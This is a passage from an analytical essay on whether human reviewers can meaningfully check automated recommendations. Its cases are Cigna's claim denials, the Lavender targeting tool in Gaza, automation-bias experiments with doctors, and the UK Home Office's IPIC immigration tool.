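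However, the codes are not always enough to decide a claim. Nick van Terheyden's doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not medically necessary. It rejected his first appeal because he had no previously documented deficiency, though a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified. A doctor who had read the record at the start might have reached the same conclusion.

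Patients have sued Cigna, and in March 2025 the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of their case proceed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. The insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that its process met this promise. The judge held that the promise did not cover an algorithm deciding while a medical director "pushes the button". He added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm. At that stage the court had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish how long the doctors took. The court also dismissed some claims by three plaintiffs because they did not rebut Cigna's evidence that PxDx had never processed their bills. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients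 Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the remaining plaintiffs asked on 30 October 2026 to represent a class of 3 million members.

### 20 seconds in Gaza

Israeli military intelligence has used a tool called Lavender in the war in Gaza, but accounts differ even on what it does. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call published an investigation based on accounts from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to Fortune's (2024) summary, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics of a militant they matched, and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the tool was right only about 90% of the time. Fortune could not verify these accounts.

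The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects them. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF said that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. A longer IDF statement (2024), last updated in October 2026, says that an analyst must assess the intelligence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander must decide whether to strike. The IDF does not say in either statement how long any of these steps takes.

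The two accounts differ partly because the military describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did, and staff under pressure can depart from a directive. But the accounts also conflict over what Lavender does. If it only organises intelligence, it gives no recommendation for an officer to override, and the 20 seconds might be one step in a longer assessment. If it ranked people, as the officers say, the 20 seconds were the whole review. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

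If the officers are right, the check was close to useless. At an error rate of 10%, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list would be wrongly marked. Confirming that a target is male would catch a woman listed by mistake, but it would miss every man listed by mistake.

The officers' account also suggests that a lack of time was not the whole explanation. One officer quoted by Common Dreams described handling dozens of targets a day. At 20 seconds each, even 90 targets take only half an hour. The Cigna director's caseload ruled out careful reading, but these officers could perhaps have spent longer on each target, depending on their other duties. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, attributes the reported haste to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to produce many targets, and fatigue. Adding staff would ease the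 fatigue but might do little about the automation bias or the pressure.

### Experiments on time pressure

Neither case can show what the same reviewers would have done with more time. Experiments can test this, and their results vary more than one might expect.

The closest match to professional review comes from pathology. In a web-based experiment reported in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. AI advice improved their estimates overall, but wrong advice sometimes led them to abandon a correct initial estimate, with an automation bias rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make them worse, because hurried experts relied more heavily on the wrong advice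 and their performance fell.

With 28 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise in reversals. The experts had also formed their own view before they saw the advice, which gave them something to defend. A claims doctor who sees "deny" before anything else has no such view, so I hesitate to conclude that hurrying her is harmless.

 

Other studies suggest that the effect of a deadline depends on the person and on the form of the advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues had people solve logic puzzles with several kinds of AI help. Time pressure changed which kinds were most useful, and participants who tended to over-rely on the AI used the help differently from those who did not. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues found that extra time helped people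 move away from an answer the AI had suggested. Giving people more time when the model had low confidence, along with an explanation, improved joint human-AI performance in cases where the model was both unsure and wrong.

These results do not support a simple rule that less time means more automation bias, but the time budget doesn't depend on such a rule. In the worked example, even an unbiased reviewer who spots every error can override at most 5% of her cases. We can also learn little from the experiments about extremes like Cigna's, since nobody can assess a medical file in 1.2 seconds, whatever their attitude to the software.

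### Fatigue is a separate problem

Reviewers can have enough time for each case and still miss errors because they are tired. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) treats fatigue as a loss of the overseer's self-control, and time pressure as a feature of the working environment. A reviewer with 20 seconds per case is short of time from the first case. One with five minutes per case may do well until the afternoon and then start approving every case. If reviewers miss errors at the same rate all day, fatigue is probably not the main cause.

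Fixing one of these problems can make the other worse. Suppose the reviewer with 240 cases gets an extra half-hour break. She has five and a half hours for the same queue, or 82.5 seconds per case, and her ceiling drops from 5% to 3.75%. The break helps only if her caseload shrinks with her hours.

### What more time costs

The most direct remedy is to cap the number of cases per reviewer. If 10% of recommendations are wrong and the reviewer should have time to correct them all, she needs 60 + (10% × 600) = 120 seconds per case. In six hours she can then handle 180 cases instead of 240. The organisation must pay for a third more reviewer time or let 60 cases a day pile up. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PxDx, told ProPublica that Cigna didn't have doctors review each denial by hand because it would have had to hire many more of them.

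A cap also fails if management bases it on an unrealistic reading time. Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes per case for prior authorisations, in which an insurer approves expensive care in advance. That is 200 times the PxDx average. But Debby Day, who worked at Cigna as a medical director, recalled colleagues telling her they could not do a good job in four minutes, according to a ProPublica report republished by PNHP, a doctors' group.

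Staff can review fewer cases in more depth without spending more time overall. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI had graded, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops recorded how people experienced the task, so they don't show whether the selective approach caught more errors.

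Whether reading fewer cases more slowly catches more errors depends on how well the organisation picks the cases. Suppose the 240 cases contain 24 errors, and a 60-second reading catches a quarter of the errors in the cases read, while a 180-second reading catches three quarters. Reading every case quickly catches six errors. Reading a random third slowly covers eight errors and also catches six. If the organisation can choose a third that contains half of the errors, the slow reading covers 12 and catches nine. An obvious method is to choose the cases in which the model is least confident, but reviewers will then be less likely to read those in which it is confidently wrong.

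The drawback is that no reviewer protects the people in the other 160 cases. If the decisions affect them significantly, those decisions count as solely automated under European and British law, and the organisation must meet the rules for them. This may still be better than reading every case quickly, which gives everyone a reviewer in name only.

A third option is to delay the effect of a decision, for instance by letting a benefit cut take effect only after two weeks, so that the person can send in missing facts. A delay doesn't give the reviewer more working time, so it achieves little unless someone has time to read what comes in. Its effects also depend on the decision. Waiting two weeks to stop a benefit costs the agency money if the cut was right, whereas waiting two weeks to start one may leave someone unable to pay the rent. An organisation can let favourable decisions take effect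 at once and delay only unfavourable ones. Cigna was well placed to do this because its patients had already been treated and only the payment was outstanding. A military strike is the opposite case because no later review can undo it.

### When the decision cannot wait

In an emergency, a longer review or a delay may not be possible. American medical device law deals with this by relying less on the clinician. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that gives recommendations to health professionals from the definition of a medical device, and so from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Among other conditions, the software must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

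The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, excludes software for time-critical decisions from this exemption because the agency considers a clinician unlikely to have time for an independent review. A typical example is an alarm that warns of a possible stroke or of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor may still disregard the alarm, but her right to do so is not a legal substitute for checking the product, and the FDA can demand evidence that the product is safe and works.

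This is a sensible way to treat an override that nobody has time to use, although regulation makes such tools slower and more expensive to bring to market. The weakness of this approach is that it depends on the software's purpose, not on how busy its users are. A tool for planning routine treatment can qualify for the exemption because a doctor could, in principle, study the basis for its advice. But a doctor with 90 seconds per patient has little more opportunity to do that than one in an emergency room.

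## What the reviewer has to know to disagree

More time helps a reviewer only if she has something to check the recommendation against. If her screen shows only the word "deny", she can look at it for ten minutes and learn nothing. To justify an override, she needs a reason that the recommendation does not already contain. She may have private information, like the Polish counsellors who heard about criminal records that the questionnaire had no answer for. She may see the underlying evidence and notice that the software misread it. Or she may know that the software often fails in similar cases.

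### Why a different opinion is not enough

A reviewer who merely disagrees with a good algorithm is usually wrong. Suppose a yes-or-no recommendation is right in 90% of cases and the reviewer, judging alone, is right in 80%. If their errors are unrelated, they will disagree in 26 cases out of 100. The algorithm will be right in 18 of these and the reviewer in eight, so if she overrides every time she disagrees, more than two thirds of her overrides will be mistakes.

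Knowing where the algorithm fails can reverse this. Suppose it gets 40% of self-employed applicants wrong, while she is still right about 80% of them. In 100 such cases, they will disagree on 44, and she will be right in 32 of those. Her judgement of any one applicant is no more accurate than before, but it now justifies an override. Private information helps more directly, by making her judgement of the case more accurate, though how well judges, for instance, use theirs is an open question.

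The assumption that the errors are unrelated is optimistic. Reviewer and algorithm often work from the same file, and a misleading document can lead both to the wrong answer. A researcher interviewed by MIT IDE, a research centre for the digital economy, says that people fail to account for this overlap when they combine their own information with an AI's. Suppose both are wrong in six cases out of 100, instead of the two expected if their errors were unrelated. When they agree, they are right about 93% of the time instead of 97%, so agreement should reassure the reviewer less than it seems to. The researcher suggests training AI tools to focus on information that people are not already looking at.

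### What the screen can show

| What the reviewer sees | What she can check with it | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Bare recommendation or score | Whether it fits what she already knows about the case | Why the software reached it |
| Confidence | Which cases deserve more of her time, if the figure is accurate | Which confident recommendations are wrong |
| Written explanation | Whether the stated reasons match the file | What the explanation leaves out |
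| Source documents | The recorded facts | Facts that nobody recorded |
| Past errors | Whether the software often gets this type of case wrong | Whether it is wrong this time |

More detail doesn't always help the reviewer. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) proposes sorting scores into a few bands, with cutoffs chosen to counteract the biases of the people who use the scores. A loan officer who reads too much into the difference between 71 and 74 would then see the same band for both.

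A confidence figure is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that recommendations marked 90% are right nine times in ten. The reviewer cannot verify that from a single case, so someone else has to check it against past outcomes. Records of past errors are more useful the more specific they are. Knowing that the software makes more mistakes with the self-employed might help her judge the file in front of her, while an overall accuracy rate of 90% does not. Source documents take the longest to use, but they are the only item that lets her find a factual mistake by herself.

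### Doctors given wrong advice

Some of the most careful experiments come from medicine, where researchers can often establish the right diagnosis and then show doctors a wrong one. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. A purported AI system suggested a rating for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

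These drops are large, but they don't show how much an AI product would harm a radiologist's work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cautions that the experiment measured reactions to a simulated system. The system's 30% error rate is also very high. The figures compare wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice, so the radiologists might have misjudged some of the mammograms on their own.

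That last problem can change the result completely. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which lung pathology software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. The pathologist's diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of those 120, but in 81 of the 93, the diagnosis made without the software had also been wrong. Counting all 93 as automation bias would greatly overstate it, because only 12 were changes from right to wrong.

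A randomised crossover study of knee scans also had this baseline. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for torn ligaments in 200 MRI scans, once with AI and once without, at least two weeks apart. AI help raised their average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. They still made 290 errors with it, and in 132 of these (45.5%), the clinician had been right without AI but switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis. The researchers attributed these errors to automation bias.

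The 45.5% is a share of the few errors that remained, so it is easy to misread. The AI was wrong in about 9% of the 8,000 readings. In those readings, clinicians who worked alone gave the right diagnosis 77% of the time. Clinicians who saw the AI's answer did so 67% of the time, a detection rate of two thirds, so the AI's influence lowered their accuracy by ten percentage points. But the AI also corrected 833 errors, more than six for every one it caused.

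These clinicians were better equipped than most reviewers. They saw the scan, the patient's medical history and a confidence figure based on the AI's past accuracy. Before the test, the researchers had also shown them examples of the AI's mistakes and warned them not to rely on it completely. Even so, when the AI was wrong, they gave up about a quarter of their correct answers. None of the 20 clinicians the researchers interviewed afterwards thought the AI had misled them, so an organisation can't detect this problem by asking its reviewers.

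Some wrong recommendations are easier to catch than others. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a 2026 study in which ten readers interpreted 60 test cases without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. When the tool missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%. When it marked something harmless, they correctly cleared 39% of the cases, up from 21% without AI. A plausible reason is that a mark gives the reader something specific to examine and reject, which she doesn't have when the tool misses a cancer.

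To reject an AI's mark on a scan, the reader must know how to examine it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain. When the AI marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable with or without AI. The groups were tiny, but the pattern makes sense because all the readers saw the same scans and only some knew enough to disagree with the AI.

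The same problem arises when doctors use language models on written cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six fictitious cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. About 70% in each group did. One group's suggestions contained deliberate, clinically significant errors, in three of the six cases according to a newsletter by Patel, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The course therefore did not make these doctors immune to bad suggestions. But the comparison, as with the mammograms, was with correct advice, so the trial does not show that they would have done better without AI.

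*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measures both the benefit and the harm of a model's advice. The accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with help from a language model. When physicians were wrong and the model was right, they took its advice 64.3% of the time. But when they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer only 64.6% of the time and gave it up about 35% of the time.

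### What a written rationale adds

An obvious remedy is to have the AI give its reasons. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a Harvard Business School experiment, tested this with 228 evaluators, including 72 experts. The evaluators screened 48 entries to a health competition run by MIT Solve, a programme that supports social enterprises. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions, in random order: no AI, a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or the same recommendation with a written rationale. A timer allowed two and a half minutes per entry.

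Evaluators who hadn't seen the AI's recommendation agreed with it 54% of the time. Seeing it raised agreement to 73%, and adding the rationale raised it only to 75%. The rationale mattered mainly when GPT-4 recommended rejecting an entry on a matter of judgement, such as whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. In those cases, the recommendation alone made evaluators 20.3 percentage points more likely to reject the entry, and adding the rationale raised that to 31.8 points. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on factual grounds, such as whether the entrant had built a prototype, the rationale made no significant difference. Experts were swayed about as much as other evaluators.

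An evaluator can look for the prototype in the application, but she has nothing to look up when the question is whether an idea is good enough, so a well-written argument may persuade her. Data on mouse clicks fit this explanation. Among evaluators who saw a rationale, those who clicked more were more likely to overturn a rejection that rested on a factual claim, though people who already doubted the AI may also have been the ones who clicked more.

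Higher agreement does not necessarily mean better choices. In a later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), both kinds of AI help improved on human screening, but recommendations with a rationale did no better than those without one. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version which concludes that rationales suppress "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects flawed advice. Evaluators turned down more entries that an independent expert panel would have passed. A panel's opinion is a less certain standard than a surgeon's finding of a torn ligament, so it is harder to be sure that a choice was wrong here than in the knee study.

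Other experiments point the same way. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians deliberately biased AI advice about hospital patients. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 572 clinicians took part, with nine cases each. JAMA's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that the biased advice lowered their accuracy and that common image-based explanations did not reduce the harm. An abstract reproduced by ScienceToStartup reports that narrative explanations increased reliance on correct and incorrect predictions alike, without a meaningful gain in accuracy. The more persuasive explanations may have made people slower and worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones. In August 2026, Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* described a study of skin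 images in which explanations sometimes did more harm than good for primary care physicians and laypeople.

### When an explanation helps

An explanation can help a reviewer tell right recommendations from wrong ones only if it tends to look different when the recommendation is wrong. Suppose a recommendation is 80% likely to be right, or odds of 4 to 1. If a convincing rationale accompanies 90% of right recommendations and 90% of wrong ones, seeing one leaves the odds at 4 to 1. If it accompanies 90% of right ones but only 45% of wrong ones, seeing one doubles the odds to 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. Language models can argue fluently for almost anything, so their rationales are often closer to the first case. Lane and colleagues add that GPT-4 generates its recommendation and its rationale by the same process of predicting text. The rationale is therefore not a record of how the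 model decided.

A reviewer can check the AI's rationale instead of judging how convincing it sounds, but she will do so only if checking takes less work than deciding the case afresh. Suppose a benefit file takes 15 minutes to read. If the explanation is "income above the limit, see the payslip on page 4", she can open page 4 and find within half a minute that the payslip belongs to someone else. If it is "the applicant's account is not credible", she has to read the whole file to test it, which is as much work as starting without the AI. If she is busy, she will probably accept the explanation without testing it. Even the payslip explanation could lead her to miss an exemption mentioned on page 11, because it directs her only to page 4.

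Some evidence suggests that the right kind of explanation improves decisions. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* found the improvement described in its title, but included only four radiologists from one institute. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, the format of the advice had a large effect on physicians' accuracy. The model's standard output raised accuracy by 5.0 percentage points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. An organisation therefore can't assume that one format of explanation will help because another did. Reviewers may also ignore explanations. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* summarises research by Alex Chan on why people turn away from available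 explanations.

### Protecting the reviewer's own judgement

An organisation can ask reviewers to record their own decision before they see the AI's recommendation. This gives them a view to defend, but the pathology experiment on time pressure showed that wrong advice can still sway them. Correct advice remains useful when it comes second. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used AI as either a first or a second opinion, and both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. This result concerns overall performance, so it does not settle which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

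Recording a judgement first takes considerably more time, because the reviewer has to do the whole job before she gets any help. In the knee study, clinicians took 14.0 seconds per scan alone and 9.4 with AI. Judging first would therefore have taken them about half as long again as working with AI, even before they looked at the AI's answer. Several of the MIT Solve evaluators suggested this design, and Lane and colleagues warn that it would demand more time and effort. A reviewer in a hurry can also defeat it by entering anything and then copying the recommendation. It makes most sense for decisions that are hard to reverse.

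Prompts that force reflection take less effort, but they need to contain some information. "Are you sure?" on every case contains no information, and people soon learn to click it away. A randomised trial tested more informative prompts with 72 AI-trained physicians, who worked on six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, which the researchers derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the group that saw only the recommendations.

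That result is encouraging, and the prompt focuses the doctor's effort on suspicious cases. But an average gain can combine a large benefit on wrong advice with a small loss on right advice, since a false red light can lead a doctor to reject a good recommendation. The three checking models may also make the same mistake as the first and show green. The light takes only a moment to read, so the added time comes mainly from the cases marked red and depends on how many there are.

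When the evidence is shown first, the reviewer opens the documents before she sees the recommendation, but she does not have to record a judgement. None of the experiments above isolates how this affects reviewers' responses to right or wrong advice. Reading the documents takes time. The organisation can reduce that time by opening them at the relevant passage, but then the software chooses what she reads.

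A link to the evidence is a poor substitute, as the study of 46 physicians suggests. When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, physicians who were wrong accepted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34% without one. But physicians who were right resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%. Whether citations help overall depends on how often the model is right. If doctor and model disagree in 100 cases and the model is right in 70, citations lead to about 30 more corrections and 17 more mistakes. If it is right in only 50, they lead to about 21 more corrections and 28 more mistakes. Many doctors seem to have treated the presence of a source as proof, though advice with citations may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the citation may not account for the whole effect.

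General training has a disappointing record. The 20-hour course in Pakistan did not prevent the harm from wrong advice. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment in which clinicians followed incorrect advice on chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable. A general warning gives a reviewer a reason to doubt all advice a little, but it does little to help her decide about a particular case. If she becomes more suspicious of all advice, she will also reject more good advice.

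The calculation for the self-employed applicants suggests that training on known failures should work better, but there is little direct evidence. The knee clinicians saw examples of the AI's mistakes, but there was no untrained group to compare them with. In the grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants liked using the AI's strengths and weaknesses to find points it had wrongly awarded, so people at least find such knowledge usable. The time needed for training does not grow with the caseload. Twenty hours of training take as long as 800 reviews of 90 seconds each, which is a much larger share of the work for a temporary worker than for someone who will do the job for years. The training also has to be repeated when the software changes, because its weak spots may move. Training can have the opposite effect if it shows only correct suggestions. The ten correct suggestions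 at the start of the mammography experiment gave the radiologists grounds to trust the system, and a supplier's well-chosen demonstration might do the same.

If an organisation knows where its software fails, it can also withhold the recommendation in those cases. The knee researchers identified a range of AI outputs that were more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them, and estimated that hiding these would reduce automation bias by 41.7%. The estimate came from a simulation that assumed clinicians would do exactly as well as they had without AI. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaborative performance* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) explores the same idea for predictions that are less accurate for some groups of patients. Withholding recommendations means losing some corrections, and someone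 who can still do the job without the software has to fully review every case in which it gives no recommendation.

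## Having to justify a disagreement

A reviewer who has found a good reason to override a recommendation still has to record the override, and many systems then require an explanation, as the Polish software did. Agreeing usually requires none. The extra work may take less than a minute, but it arises every time she has doubts. Designers can build this difference into an ordinary screen without writing any rule that discourages overrides, as in a British immigration tool.

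### Accepting and rejecting in IPIC

The Home Office, the UK ministry responsible for immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to choose which migrants' cases its staff should consider next for enforcement and other action. The ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), which settled a dispute over access to documents about IPIC, quotes the ministry's description of the tool. IPIC applies "business rules", each of which includes or excludes records that meet certain conditions, and lists the matching cases in order of priority. The Home Office says it is not trained and does no profiling. On this description, IPIC is a set of hand-written rules, though campaigners call it an AI tool.

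Accounts differ on what IPIC recommends. The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC only proposes which case a caseworker should prioritise, and never whether to grant an application or bail. *Automating the hostile environment*, by the campaign group Privacy International, reports that training material mentions recommendations about bail conditions, deportations and the settlement scheme for EU citizens. The group spent a year obtaining this material through freedom of information requests. The two descriptions may be closer than they sound, because a proposal to consider someone for deportation is not a deportation order. Such a proposal still affects whom officials look at and what they have in mind when they open the file.

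The Home Office's *IPIC* (2023), a user guide for teams handling people who must report regularly to the immigration authorities, explains each step. An official selects a region, one or more types of action and a range of reporting dates. IPIC then lists the recommended cases, and she works down from the top. For each case, she reads the details under several tabs and must also look the person up in the ministry's main case system before deciding. She can then accept the recommendation, reject it or put it on hold.

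To accept, the official clicks "accept" and then "confirm". To reject, she must also tick at least one reason from a list. If no listed reason fits, she must tick "reason not listed" and explain the rejection in writing. Otherwise the text box is optional, though filling it in is desirable according to the guide. Putting a case on hold also requires a reason, so an official who is unsure has more to fill in than one who agrees.

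Privacy International objects that officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and asks what would stop busy staff from rubber-stamping when that is so much less work. The guide supports the complaint about asymmetry, but officials often only have to tick a reason, which is much less work than the written justification in Poland. Officials whose reason is not on the list have more to do, and they are likely to include those with private information about the person.

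Rejecting may not take more work overall. After accepting a recommendation, an official still has to book the action in the main case system, a step that rejecting avoids. If booking takes five minutes and ticking a reason for rejection takes five seconds, an official who wanted to minimize work would reject everything. Anyone assessing such a tool should therefore time the whole task, including any work done after the reviewer leaves the screen.

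### Which decision can be changed later

Privacy International also found in the training material that officials have longer to change their decision after rejecting a recommendation than after accepting one. There may be an innocent reason, because once someone has booked the action, changing the decision in IPIC alone would leave the two systems in conflict.

Even so, the arrangement gives more time to correct the less dangerous mistake. Wrongly rejecting a recommendation to act against someone usually delays the Home Office, while wrongly accepting it may mean the person faces enforcement action that should never have started. If an official learned a week later that the person was seriously ill, and only rejections could still be reversed, she could not change an acceptance. The Home Office points out that accepting a recommendation does not by itself start the action, so she may be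 able to stop it in the other system, though she would have to undo a booking there rather than change her answer.

### The Home Office's reply and the complaint

The Home Office's main answer is that staff decide. It told the ICO that a member of staff considers each recommendation, that staff are free and encouraged to reject inappropriate ones, and that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them. In November 2024 the ICO accepted that IPIC was not an automated decision-making tool. But the ICO was deciding whether the Home Office could keep parts of the documents secret, and ruled that it could. It did not rule on whether the human review is meaningful under data protection law.

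The absence of targets for accepting recommendations matters, because such a target would put far more pressure on officials than a tick box. But it does not fully answer Privacy International, which was concerned about backlogs and general casework targets, which make any extra step unwelcome. The Home Office could do more to settle the matter by publishing how often officials reject each type of recommendation. The figures should not be hard to produce, because IPIC already sorts cases into accepted, rejected and on-hold tabs and shows a count on each.

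On 18 August 2025 the campaigners returned to the ICO, this time with a data protection complaint about IPIC and a second tool, which recommends whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* lists eight legal claims, including that the human review is inadequate and that some decisions may be solely automated. It attributes these problems to inconsistent guidance and "design nudges" towards acceptance. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that the group wants an enforcement notice to stop the Home Office from processing personal data with either tool.

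The ICO does not appear to have announced an outcome of the complaint by early December 2026. Its November reprimand of the Home Office, announced in *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, concerns Helios, a border watchlist system, and has no bearing on it. The old Article 22 still governs the decisions that the group complained about in 2025.

### What a justification box does to behaviour

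None of this shows that officials would reject more recommendations if the reasons screen were removed. Showing that would require comparing people who face such a screen with people who don't. Medicine has some good studies that do this, though their prompts followed fixed rules and involved no AI.

Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, studied 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. They looked at illnesses such as colds, flu and acute bronchitis, for which guidelines advise against antibiotics. The researchers randomly assigned each practice to none, some or all of three measures for 18 months. One measure was a prompt that asked clinicians who ordered an antibiotic for such an illness to write a reason, which went into the patient's record. The record showed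 "no justification given" if the clinician left the box empty, and nothing if she cancelled the prescription.

In practices with the prompt, the share of these visits that ended in an antibiotic prescription fell from 23.2% to 5.2%, compared with a fall from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control practices. The prompt therefore accounts for about seven percentage points of the 18-point fall. Prescribing may have fallen in the control practices because every clinician received some education about the guidelines, or because they knew that researchers were watching.

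A clinician could get past the prompt without typing a word, so effort can't be the whole explanation. Clinicians were probably deterred more by the prospect of colleagues seeing a weak or missing reason. The effect also seems to have depended on the prompt staying in place. *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care 12 Months After Stopping Interventions* (Linder, Meeker and colleagues, 2017) reports that in the year after the prompt was switched off, inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the practices that had used it, while continuing to fall in the control practices.

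A much stronger barrier had a larger effect and a worse side effect. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested an alert against prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because the combination can cause dangerous bleeding. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 hospital clinicians in Philadelphia to either a control group or an alert that was almost impossible to get past. Clinicians gave up the order after 57.2% of the alerts (111 of 194), compared with 13.5% (20 of 148) in the control group.

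The trial ended early, after about six months, because four patients in the alert group had waited too long for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. Clinicians in the alert group gave up 111 orders. At the control group's rate, they would have given up about 26, so the alert stopped roughly 85 more, or about 21 for each delay. Whether the alert did more good than harm depends on how many of those 85 orders would have led to bleeding, but the trial didn't measure how much bleeding the alert prevented.

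A weak demand, by contrast, may achieve nothing. In another trial published the same year, Strom and colleagues tested alerts about prescribing warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers. An alert that required a response worked no better than one that only appeared on the screen, and clinicians in both groups dropped only about a quarter of the orders. Doctors override most drug alerts, so they are used to dismissing them. The trials involved different drugs and settings, so their results aren't neatly comparable, but they suggest that requiring a click influences clinicians much less than requiring a reason that someone will read.

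### What carries over to AI recommendations

The antibiotic trial is good evidence that a justification box influences decisions as well as recording them. People who are free to depart from advice do so less often when they have to give a reason that others will read. There is no obvious reason for this to depend on whether the advice comes from a guideline or a machine-learning model.

Whether the change is an improvement depends on how often the recommendation is right. For a cold, the advice against antibiotics is nearly always right, so almost every departure that the prompt prevented was a mistake. An AI recommendation may be wrong in one case out of ten, and then a box that discourages overrides would also make people less likely to correct those errors.

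Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Without a justification box, reviewers override 60 of the wrong ones and 40 of the right ones. They miss 40 errors and introduce 40, so 80 final decisions are wrong. Adding the box cuts the number of overrides from 100 to 75.

| | Correct overrides | Mistaken overrides | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No box | 60 | 40 | 80 |
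| Box deters a quarter of each kind | 45 | 30 | 85 |
| Box deters mainly mistaken overrides | 55 | 20 | 65 |

The override rate is 7.5% with either box, but one makes decisions worse and the other improves them. We could expect the improvement if good reasons are easier to write down than poor ones. That seems plausible when the reason is a fact, such as a payslip that belongs to someone else, but less so when an experienced caseworker has a justified suspicion that she finds hard to put into words, or when she is short of time.

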